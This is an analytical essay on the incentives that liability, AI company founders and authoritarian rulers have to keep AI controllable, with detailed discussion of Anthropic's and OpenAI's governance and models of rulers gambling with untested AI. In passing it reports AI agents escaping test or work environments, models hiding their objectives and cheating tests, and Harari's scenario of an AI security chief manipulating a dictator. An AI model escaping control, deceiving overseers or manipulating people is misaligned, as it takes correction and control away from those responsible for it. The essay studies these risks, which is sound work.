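Even under uncertainty, a regulator can refuse permission to train or release a system until the developer shows that the system is safe. A refusal could cost a company like Anthropic far more than victims could collect in a lawsuit. Regulators can also use this power without waiting for a near miss. But they may hesitate because using it is costly, especially if rivals abroad would carry on.

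Open models are especially difficult for liability to deal with. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it released a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a weapon. But if Chinese developers learned from the model, and the extra competition led OpenAI to hurry and cause an accident, no court would hold Meta liable. An insurer could not monitor or withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. It might charge so much that smaller developers stopped releasing open models, including harmless ones, much as the Texas bonds drove small drillers out of business. Weil accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

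He also concedes that private lawsuits become less effective if a government takes over AI development. A government can limit when people may sue it, and any damages it pays come from taxpayers rather than from the officials who took the risk.

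## What founders have said, and what they have given up for it

If the law makes a developer pay too little for a catastrophe it causes, how careful the developer is may depend on its leaders' convictions. Most of the people who built the leading AI companies have said for years that the technology could go disastrously wrong. Such warnings require little sacrifice and can even help a company, because they attract staff who worry about safety and make the product seem powerful to customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

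A stated concern is better evidence of motive when the speaker gives up money, speed or power to act on it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly expects the real test for Anthropic to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

A company that cared only about its future profits would also pay for some precautions, so sacrifices suggest conviction only when they exceed what profit would justify. They also have to be made for the sake of keeping AI controllable. A developer might give up a great deal to stop criminals or governments from misusing its models and still neglect controllability.

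### A decade of warnings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the best-known estimate of the risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his probability that AI destroys humanity as 10 to 25 percent. But when Amodei gave that range in 2023, he was talking about a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and he included misuse and wars that AI might provoke, so his probability for a loss of control alone must be lower. In September 2025 he said there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He wrote about the dangers again in January 2026, in an essay that *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) puts at 19,000 words.

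Some of his staff are more specific. On 9 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction. Fortune (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "greater than 10 percent". Other reports misstated this as at most 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

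Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped found OpenAI later that year. By June 2025 he sounded much more hopeful, though he still wanted to solve alignment before making superintelligence widely available. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in October 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In July 2025 he declined to give a probability of disaster but called it non-zero and probably not negligible. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

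Elon Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014 and put the chance of it destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent in 2024. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He registered his own AI company, xAI, that month.

A founder who gives a high estimate of the danger is not necessarily putting the public first. The rich, selfish founder in Jones's model would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth and a longer life, so someone could believe Amodei's figures and still want to go ahead for their own sake.

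The founders have also asked for a slower pace. In June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that chief executives of several leading companies also called for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation. A company that asks for a slowdown binding on everyone gives up nothing until the others accept. But the request still has some value as evidence, because a government could act on it.

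### Who owns Anthropic and who votes

Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail about its founders' position than any other leading AI company has published. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021, and each still holds about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates that each stake is about 1.4 percent of the company, and that the seven together hold about 10 percent. At the 4 December share price, each stake was worth about $29 billion.

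Their votes do not depend on those stakes. Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
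| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders therefore control the general vote while bearing about a tenth of the shareholders' losses. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never held extra votes before, and that the extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. That protection applies whether shareholders are calling for caution or speed.

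According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast it. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the founders' company.

### How independent the trust is

The founders have given up power mainly through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust's five trustees as financially disinterested, so they should have no personal reason to favour profit over safety. The trustees choose their own successors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter from before the share sale that would let other shareholders overrule the trustees, though the trust agreement is not public.

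Founders and employees together can stop the trust from using its majority. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, and employees then vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats, as many as the founders elect, and needs the support of either the committee or the employees to outvote them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

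One trust seat on the board was vacant at the time of the October filing, which left each side with three directors. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

It is also unclear how much the trustees would press for control research. They are the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, thinks this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

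The power to appoint directors also doesn't determine who can stop a dangerous release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to refer such a decision to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepts that the filing identifies who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would hold if Anthropic missed a revenue target, which nobody can know until it happens.

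Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Directors who delayed a profitable model for safety would therefore be well protected if investors sued. The status does less to oblige the founders to be careful, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. A member of the public who lost electricity because of an escaped AI agent could not.

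### Pledges to give the money away

Each founder has promised to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the combined promise at nearly $80 billion at the private share price of spring 2026. At December's price it would be worth about twice that. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not set when they will give or to whom.

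If the founders keep their pledge, they will give up a huge amount of money, which would be strong evidence that they are not mainly trying to get rich. They would give up no power, though, because a founder who kept 2 percent of their original Class A shares could still help decide how the controlling share votes. Amodei's January essay explained the pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth, and it is not about controllability.

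The pledge could make founders more or less cautious. A founder who regards the promised shares as already gone would lose less than $6 billion, rather than $29 billion, if Anthropic collapsed, and would gain correspondingly less if a gamble succeeded. But the whole $29 billion is still at stake for a founder who cares about what the charities would do with the money.

Founders who sell shares would keep that money even if a disaster later caused the company to collapse. The October filing lists all seven founders as sellers but leaves the amounts blank. Selling even 1 percent of a founder's stake at December's price would bring in $290 million. Bank executives who had cashed out large sums before 2008 were in a similar position.

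### OpenAI and the founder without shares

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation can appoint and remove every director and received 26 percent of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a stake of that size would be worth about $220 billion. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and the restructuring did not give him any.

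Altman therefore stood to lose little money directly if OpenAI collapsed, but he also had no shares that could multiply in value if its risks paid off. He is rich from other investments. OpenAI gives him mostly influence and fame. Bostrom's phrase "profits and glory" includes these, but the size of his shareholding doesn't reflect them.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangements are clearer than Anthropic's about who can stop a model. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the non-profit foundation's safety committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, thinks it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".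 The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote.

Legal power may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not over safety concerns, so the episode does not show what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model. It does suggest that employees can side with a popular chief executive against the people meant to oversee him. Anthropic's employees, who might have to settle a dispute over a trust director, might be more independent. At least two of them publicly supported parts of Coxon's criticism in September.

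Hassabis gave up control much earlier, when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Their later attempt to win more independence failed in 2021. He can act on his convictions about what Google builds only as far as the company lets him.

### Costly acts, and what they protected against

Anthropic has given up more in public than its rivals, but mostly to prevent misuse.

| Anthropic's act in 2026 | Main danger | Main cost to Anthropic |
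|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms (February) | Misuse by a government | Federal customers, and a legal fight |
| Restricting Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Misuse by hackers | About two months of wider sales |
| Suspending live internet access in evaluations (October) | Loss of control | Less realistic tests |
| Delaying the training of its next model | Loss of control | Speed |

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Nolan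 reports that Anthropic thinks its reputation could suffer lasting harm even if it wins.

This refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will put revenue at risk for a principle. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was still more than 13 times that of a year earlier, but nobody could have counted on that in February. The refusal was also partly about control, because Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human supervision. But it would not have made Anthropic's own tests or training any safer.

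Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had a model as good at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards. It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up in the meantime. Mythos was large and expensive to run, so Anthropic might have limited access anyway, and the restriction was excellent publicity.

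The suspension of internet access dealt directly with control, since Anthropic's models had been acting on real websites during tests. But it required little sacrifice, it came after the harm, and investors were about to read the prospectus, so a company that cared only about its share price might well have done the same.

Disclosure would be another way to show concern about control without giving up much. On 2 September Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside the closed environment it was authorised to work in. Anthropic reported further incidents five weeks later. Outsiders cannot tell whether control is improving unless they know how many incidents there were and how hard anyone had looked for them.

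Sellers reported that Anthropic delayed its next model. This may be the most telling of these acts because Anthropic gave up speed to reduce the danger of losing control. Its significance depends on how long the delay is. A few weeks might make almost no difference to Anthropic, whereas several months could lose it the lead.

### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It gave up little by making the promise while such models were far off, and it withdrew the promise as they came closer. If a company's concern is judged by what it gives up to act on it, this counts heavily against Anthropic.

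Anthropic still publishes rules about when it will strengthen its safeguards or slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax such rules, but thinks it should need much better reasons than it does now, especially when a release is pending. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's policies always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harms its chatbots could already cause.

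OpenAI's record on such promises is no better. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former members said they had not received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said safety had taken a back seat to products. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

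The pursuit of self-improving AI affects control most directly. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's leaders are going ahead although they evidently know about the problem, and the company admits some of the danger. According to Nolan, it tells investors that its models already perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at hiding their objectives.

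In June, Anthropic restricted its customers' use of its new model, Fable 5, for some AI research. When someone tried to use it to build their own advanced AI, it switched to a less capable model. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible to the people it affected. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed the reverse. He argued that the frontier would not advance if the laboratory with the best model agreed not to use it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard's scheme might not work, because a rival could use the model to catch up and then keep advancing. But it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, whereas the restriction Anthropic chose mainly burdened others.

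### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center cites the February change to the pause commitments and says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

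The list is unusual because it includes both people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up, who presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, was the victim of OpenAI's escaped agents and distributes the open models that compete with Anthropic's. The number and fame of the signatories add little to the evidence. The charge about the pause commitments doesn't depend on who signed, because Anthropic did drop those commitments.

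The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single it out because it presents itself as the safe one. That is a fair complaint about its marketing, but it does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when Coxon said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The comparison with the industry does not answer Coxon, who thinks the whole industry is too reckless.

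### If we stop, someone worse will win

Founders' more serious defence is that several companies and at least two countries have the money and knowledge to build very powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one developer takes part. If a careful developer stops, the world gains little time and a less careful developer takes the lead. If it stays at the frontier, it can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical, and speak to governments with authority. All of that requires expensive chips, which it can afford only by selling competitive products. On this view, someone worried about the public would race. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the February change in these terms, telling TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

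This argument has some merit. Developers seem to differ in how well they control their models, judging by Gray Swan's cheating tests. If Anthropic vanished, some of its customers would move to models that cheat more.

But every company in the race can say the same, and most have. Musk and Altman started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could do better. Musk then founded xAI, complaining about both OpenAI and Google. Each time, people who feared a careless rival added another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make a disaster more likely.

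That everyone makes the argument does not mean that everyone is wrong, since one developer may really be the most careful. Whether it should race depends on how likely it is to win, how much safer its system would be, and how much its presence speeds everyone up. Suppose a rival's system would cause a catastrophe with probability r and the careful developer's with a lower probability c. The careful developer wins with probability w if it takes part, and its taking part adds d to the overall risk by making the others hurry. Racing reduces the danger only if

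w(r − c) > d.

If the developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its system would carry a 15 percent risk instead of 30 percent, racing is justified only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk. If its founders overrate their own care and believe their system would carry a 5 percent risk, they will accept up to 8.3 points. These figures are invented, but the bias is likely to be real, because founders are judging their own safety work, and tens of billions of dollars and a place in history depend on what they conclude.

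The defence also becomes weaker as a developer gets further ahead. A company in third place can say that stopping would change nothing, but the leading company could use some of its lead for safety work without letting a careless rival pass. Anthropic's revised policy reflected this, according to TIME, because it still provided for a delay if the company's leaders thought it was ahead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. But they would make both judgments when the lead was worth most to them.

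Sincere believers in the argument should also want rules that bind everyone, since such rules would remove their reason to race. In July 2026 Amodei backed mandatory safety testing for all capable AI systems (Quartz, 2026). Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, which fits the defence well. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. If true, that would conflict with the defence unless the company had good reasons to think those bills would have done little for safety.

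## What rulers stand to lose, and whether it protects the public

An authoritarian ruler stands to lose more than a founder if AI escapes control, and has fewer ways to limit the loss in advance. A ruler can't spread the risk the way an investor can by buying shares in fifty companies. A founder who loses confidence in a project can resign and keep their money, whereas a ruler who resigns hands the police and the courts to a successor who may want revenge. Rulers also have no legal process like bankruptcy, which ends most claims on a company, to stop their enemies from seeking punishment.

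The danger of losing power depends mostly on how a ruler loses it. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, studied 2,130 national leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. In the year after leaving office, 8 percent of those who left according to their country's rules, for example by losing an election, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who fell to a coup, a revolt or some other breach of the rules. In the second group, about 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died.

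An AI system that turned the police against a ruler would be more like a coup than a lost election, so the higher figure seems more relevant. But Goemans explains that people who seize power punish their predecessor to prevent a comeback, and an AI system might not need to. Human rivals who took advantage of the confusion might be a greater danger to the ruler.

Some rulers do escape safely. The political scientist Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda, who fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. In *It's distasteful*, Klaas (2016) reports that 6.5 percent of rulers who have left power in non-Western countries since 1989 went to jail and 2 percent were killed. These figures are much lower than Goemans's figures for coups and revolts because they include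 peaceful departures.

### An AI security chief

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have particular reason to fear AI subordinates. Dictators have always had to worry about the people who command their guards and decide what news reaches them. Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control the flow of information. Sejanus was the most powerful man in Rome for several years.

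An AI system that ran a country's surveillance could end up in the same position. Harari imagines one that warns a dictator that the defence minister is planning a coup, and asks for permission to kill him. A dictator who always agrees is no longer really in charge, but refusing could get him killed if the warning is true, and he can check it only by consulting the same system. Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one person. An AI that manipulated an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts and the state governors.

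Dictators protect themselves from human security chiefs by having rival forces watch one another. That would work less well if all the forces ran on copies of the same AI model, since one fault could affect every copy at once.

A ruler who understood all this would have good reason to pay for research on keeping AI controllable. Unlike a founder, a ruler can fund that research with tax money and order every developer in the country to slow down together, while a founder who slows down alone may lose to a competitor.

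However, a ruler may fear being overthrown by people more than losing control of AI. In Goemans's data, foreign forces removed only 43 leaders, and domestic forces carried out the great majority of irregular removals. An AI police force that never joined a plot would protect a ruler from the most common threat. A ruler who expects a coup next year may therefore accept a system that could escape control in five years.

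### A ruler's share of the economy

Economic self-interest gives a ruler some direct reason to care about the public, which fear of overthrow does not. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has and moves on. A stationary bandit settles down, drives other bandits away and takes part of each year's output as tax. Because a richer village pays more tax, the stationary bandit gains from keeping the peace and providing public goods, such as roads. Olson calls this an "encompassing interest" and thinks a secure autocrat has one in the whole country.

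Suppose a ruler can spend a fifth of national output as they please, and an escaped AI system would cut output by $1 trillion a year for ten years. The ruler would lose $2 trillion, ignoring interest. In the earlier worked example, owners with $1.5 trillion at stake spent $11.0 billion on control. With $2 trillion at stake, the ruler would spend $13.9 billion, even without fear of losing power. Doubling the damage to the economy would double the ruler's loss but leave the owners' loss unchanged.

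This works only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains more by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time left. A ruler who expected to lose power in two years would lose only $400 billion in taxes from the same disaster. In the worked example, spending on control starts to pay at $500 billion, so this ruler would spend nothing.

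Even a secure ruler would count only the harm that reduces tax revenue. Injuries to pensioners cost the treasury little, and harm to foreigners may cost it nothing. AI could further weaken the link between harm to the public and lost revenue. If machines did most of the work, a ruler could keep most of the revenue while much of the population suffered.

Some rulers don't care that much about revenue, either. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as a kind of profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people and badly damaged the economy, but Mao still led the Communist Party until he died in 1976.

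### Putting a ruler into the model

The earlier model of spending on control needs only one change to describe a ruler. In place of the company's value, it needs the value that the ruler puts on power and life, V. A disaster may or may not bring the ruler down, so the model also needs the chance that it would, q. The ruler then chooses the spending x that minimises

x + p(x) · q · V,

where p(x) is again the chance of a disaster. The harm to the public, H, does not appear. Olson's argument would add the taxes lost during the rest of the reign, which the following figures leave out.

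V can be very large because the ruler pays for precautions with public money. A ruler who would spend $50 billion from the treasury to lower the chance of an overthrow by one percentage point values staying in power and alive at $5 trillion. The table keeps the other numbers from the worked example, in which a disaster causes $20 trillion of harm.

| Value put on power and life | Chance that the disaster topples the ruler | Spending on control | Remaining chance of disaster | Average harm to everyone |
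|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 trillion | Certain | $46.1 billion | 0.02% | $4 billion |
| $5 trillion | Certain | $23.0 billion | 0.2% | $40 billion |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 4 | $9.2 billion | 0.8% | $160 billion |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 20 | nothing | 2% | $400 billion |

The most anxious of these rulers spends more than the $36.9 billion that would be best for society. So the public may be safer with a frightened ruler than with a company whose owners have $1.5 trillion at stake, provided a disaster would certainly end the ruler's reign. The public may be less safe if the ruler would probably stay in power afterward.

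A ruler's loss is also limited, because a ruler can lose power and life only once. If the disaster did $200 trillion of harm instead of $20 trillion, society would want to spend $59.9 billion on control, but none of the rulers in the table would spend any more. A ruler's limit is higher than a shareholder's, but in both cases other people bear any harm beyond it. Even if the disaster killed everyone, a selfish ruler, like a selfish founder, would count only their own life.

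### Protecting the palace

A ruler can also spend money on lowering q, the chance that a disaster reaches them, without making the AI system less likely to escape. For example, they could keep human bodyguards, run the palace on a separate network and keep the AI system from ever controlling the army units around the capital.

The ruler who values power and life at $5 trillion, and whom a disaster would certainly topple, spends $23.0 billion on control and bears a remaining expected loss of $10 billion, for a total of about $33 billion. If $5 billion spent on guards and separate networks would cut the chance that a disaster topples them to 1 in 20, the ruler would buy these and spend nothing on control, and their total cost would fall to $10 billion. The chance of a disaster would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent, and the expected harm to everyone from $40 billion to $400 billion.

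Real rulers would probably do some of both, since no guard is perfectly reliable. But the example shows why a ruler's fear is a poor substitute for concern about the public: many disasters threaten only the ruler or only the public.

| Event | Danger to the ruler | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The AI that runs the police stops obeying anyone | High | High |
| An agent escapes from a company and shuts down hospitals abroad | Low | High, in other countries |
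| An agent cuts off power to a distant province for a month | Low, unless unrest spreads | High |
| A rival gets the passwords to the police AI and has the ruler arrested | High | Depends on the rival |
| The police AI refuses an order to shoot protesters | High | Protesters are safer |

In August 1991, members of a Soviet special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. To the plotters, this refusal was a failure of control. A ruler who spent heavily on making AI obedient would reduce the danger of an escape, but would also end up with a police force that could not refuse such orders.

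A ruler also depends on subordinates to report dangers. An engineer who notices that the police AI has started to ignore instructions may keep quiet for fear of punishment, and no independent newspaper or court will expose the problem. Even a ruler who is terrified of losing control might therefore not hear about the early signs.

### When a ruler has little left to lose

So far we have assumed that the ruler is secure apart from the danger from AI, but a ruler who already expects to fall faces a very different choice. Political scientists use the bankers' phrase "gambling for resurrection" for leaders who take a desperate risk because failure would hardly make their position worse. George Downs and David Rocke applied it to war in 1994. As Goemans explains the reasoning, a leader may start a war if defeat would barely raise their chance of losing office and victory would let them stay longer.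 The leader's punishment is "truncated", meaning that it can't get much worse.

In a 2000 study, Goemans used the same idea to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. Their expectations about what would happen to them after losing office explained this decision, which the chance of losing office alone could not.

Idi Amin's war in 1978 is a smaller example. Amin had been purging his inner circle, and soldiers loyal to his deputy revolted. Some escaped into Tanzania, and Amin sent his army across the border after them. Observers at the time agreed that he mainly wanted to deal with the threat from his own forces. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, and Tanzanian commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left them to look like battle casualties. The war gave Tanzania and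 Ugandan dissidents reason to march on Kampala, and Amin fell the next year.

Goemans's statistics only partly support the idea. Leaders who started an international conflict were less likely to be overthrown in a coup or revolt, while defeat made this more likely. But leaders choose whether to start a conflict, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Victory also did less to keep leaders in power than he had expected.

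A dictator who is likely to lose power could gamble with AI in much the same way. Suppose a ruler has a 90 percent chance of being overthrown in a coup this year. Handing the police and army to an untested AI system would prevent a coup, but there would be a 40 percent chance that the system escaped control and brought the ruler down. The ruler would accept, because this would cut the chance of losing power from 90 to 40 percent. A secure ruler with a 5 percent chance of a coup would refuse the same system, because it would raise that chance from 5 to 40 percent. If the system escaped, the public would suffer the same disaster under either ruler, but neither ruler has to take that harm into account.

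The indebted AI developer described earlier would gamble for similar reasons. But lenders can often take over a failing company and replace its managers before they gamble. Nobody has the legal power to do that to a dictator, and the AI system would be there to catch anyone who plotted to remove him.

Fear of a harsh fate after losing power can also make a ruler slower to stop a system that is going wrong. Debs and Goemans propose in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are readier to make concessions for peace when losing office would hurt them less. Switching off the AI that runs the police would also be a concession, because it would leave the ruler exposed to revolt until human officers could take over. A ruler who saw a 30 percent chance that the system was escaping control, and a 50 percent chance of a revolt without it, would leave it running. A founder who suspected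 that a product was escaping control would lose revenue by switching it off, but would probably not lose their freedom.

Offering rulers a safer way out might therefore reduce the danger. Klaas argues that giving despots an exit, however distasteful, can prevent bloodshed because they often know they have nothing to lose by fighting on. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* describes how comfortable exile once served as a "golden parachute" for rulers such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who retired to Hawaii. But a ruler who expects a comfortable exile has less to fear from a disaster, and so less reason to prevent one.

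### What Chinese officials have written

China is the best place to look for evidence of how an authoritarian government regards the danger, because it develops some of the world's most capable models and its officials have written about losing control of them. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), China's internet regulator first described the danger in a safety framework in September 2024. The regulator could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 it issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that AI should "always remain under human control".

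On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors evidently stood by it.

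jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The warning is also a small part of the essay. 青原 gives as much attention to faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids, the gap between rich and poor countries, and export controls by unnamed countries. 青原 asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and suggests that they first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and public health.

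On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers and operators are to manage their risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden, they will get transition periods and "sandboxes", which let companies try out products under looser rules. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China does not yet have a national law devoted to AI. Wang also said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and called for joint work on standards and warnings, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

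The motive behind these warnings is hard to infer. Officials might write them because they fear for the public, because they fear for the Party's hold on power, or because they want to embarrass the United States. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a July commentary on Qiushi's website, quite openly tries to embarrass the United States. It attributes OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to American policy that puts the market first and pays little attention to safety, and it rejects any suggestion of giving up on AI. Chinese models have similar faults. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute.

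Translation is also a difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials may use it to cover political stability too. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere.

None of these statements describes a danger to the Party's own rule, but this is weak evidence that the Party sees none, because a government worried about its AI police would not want its rivals to know.

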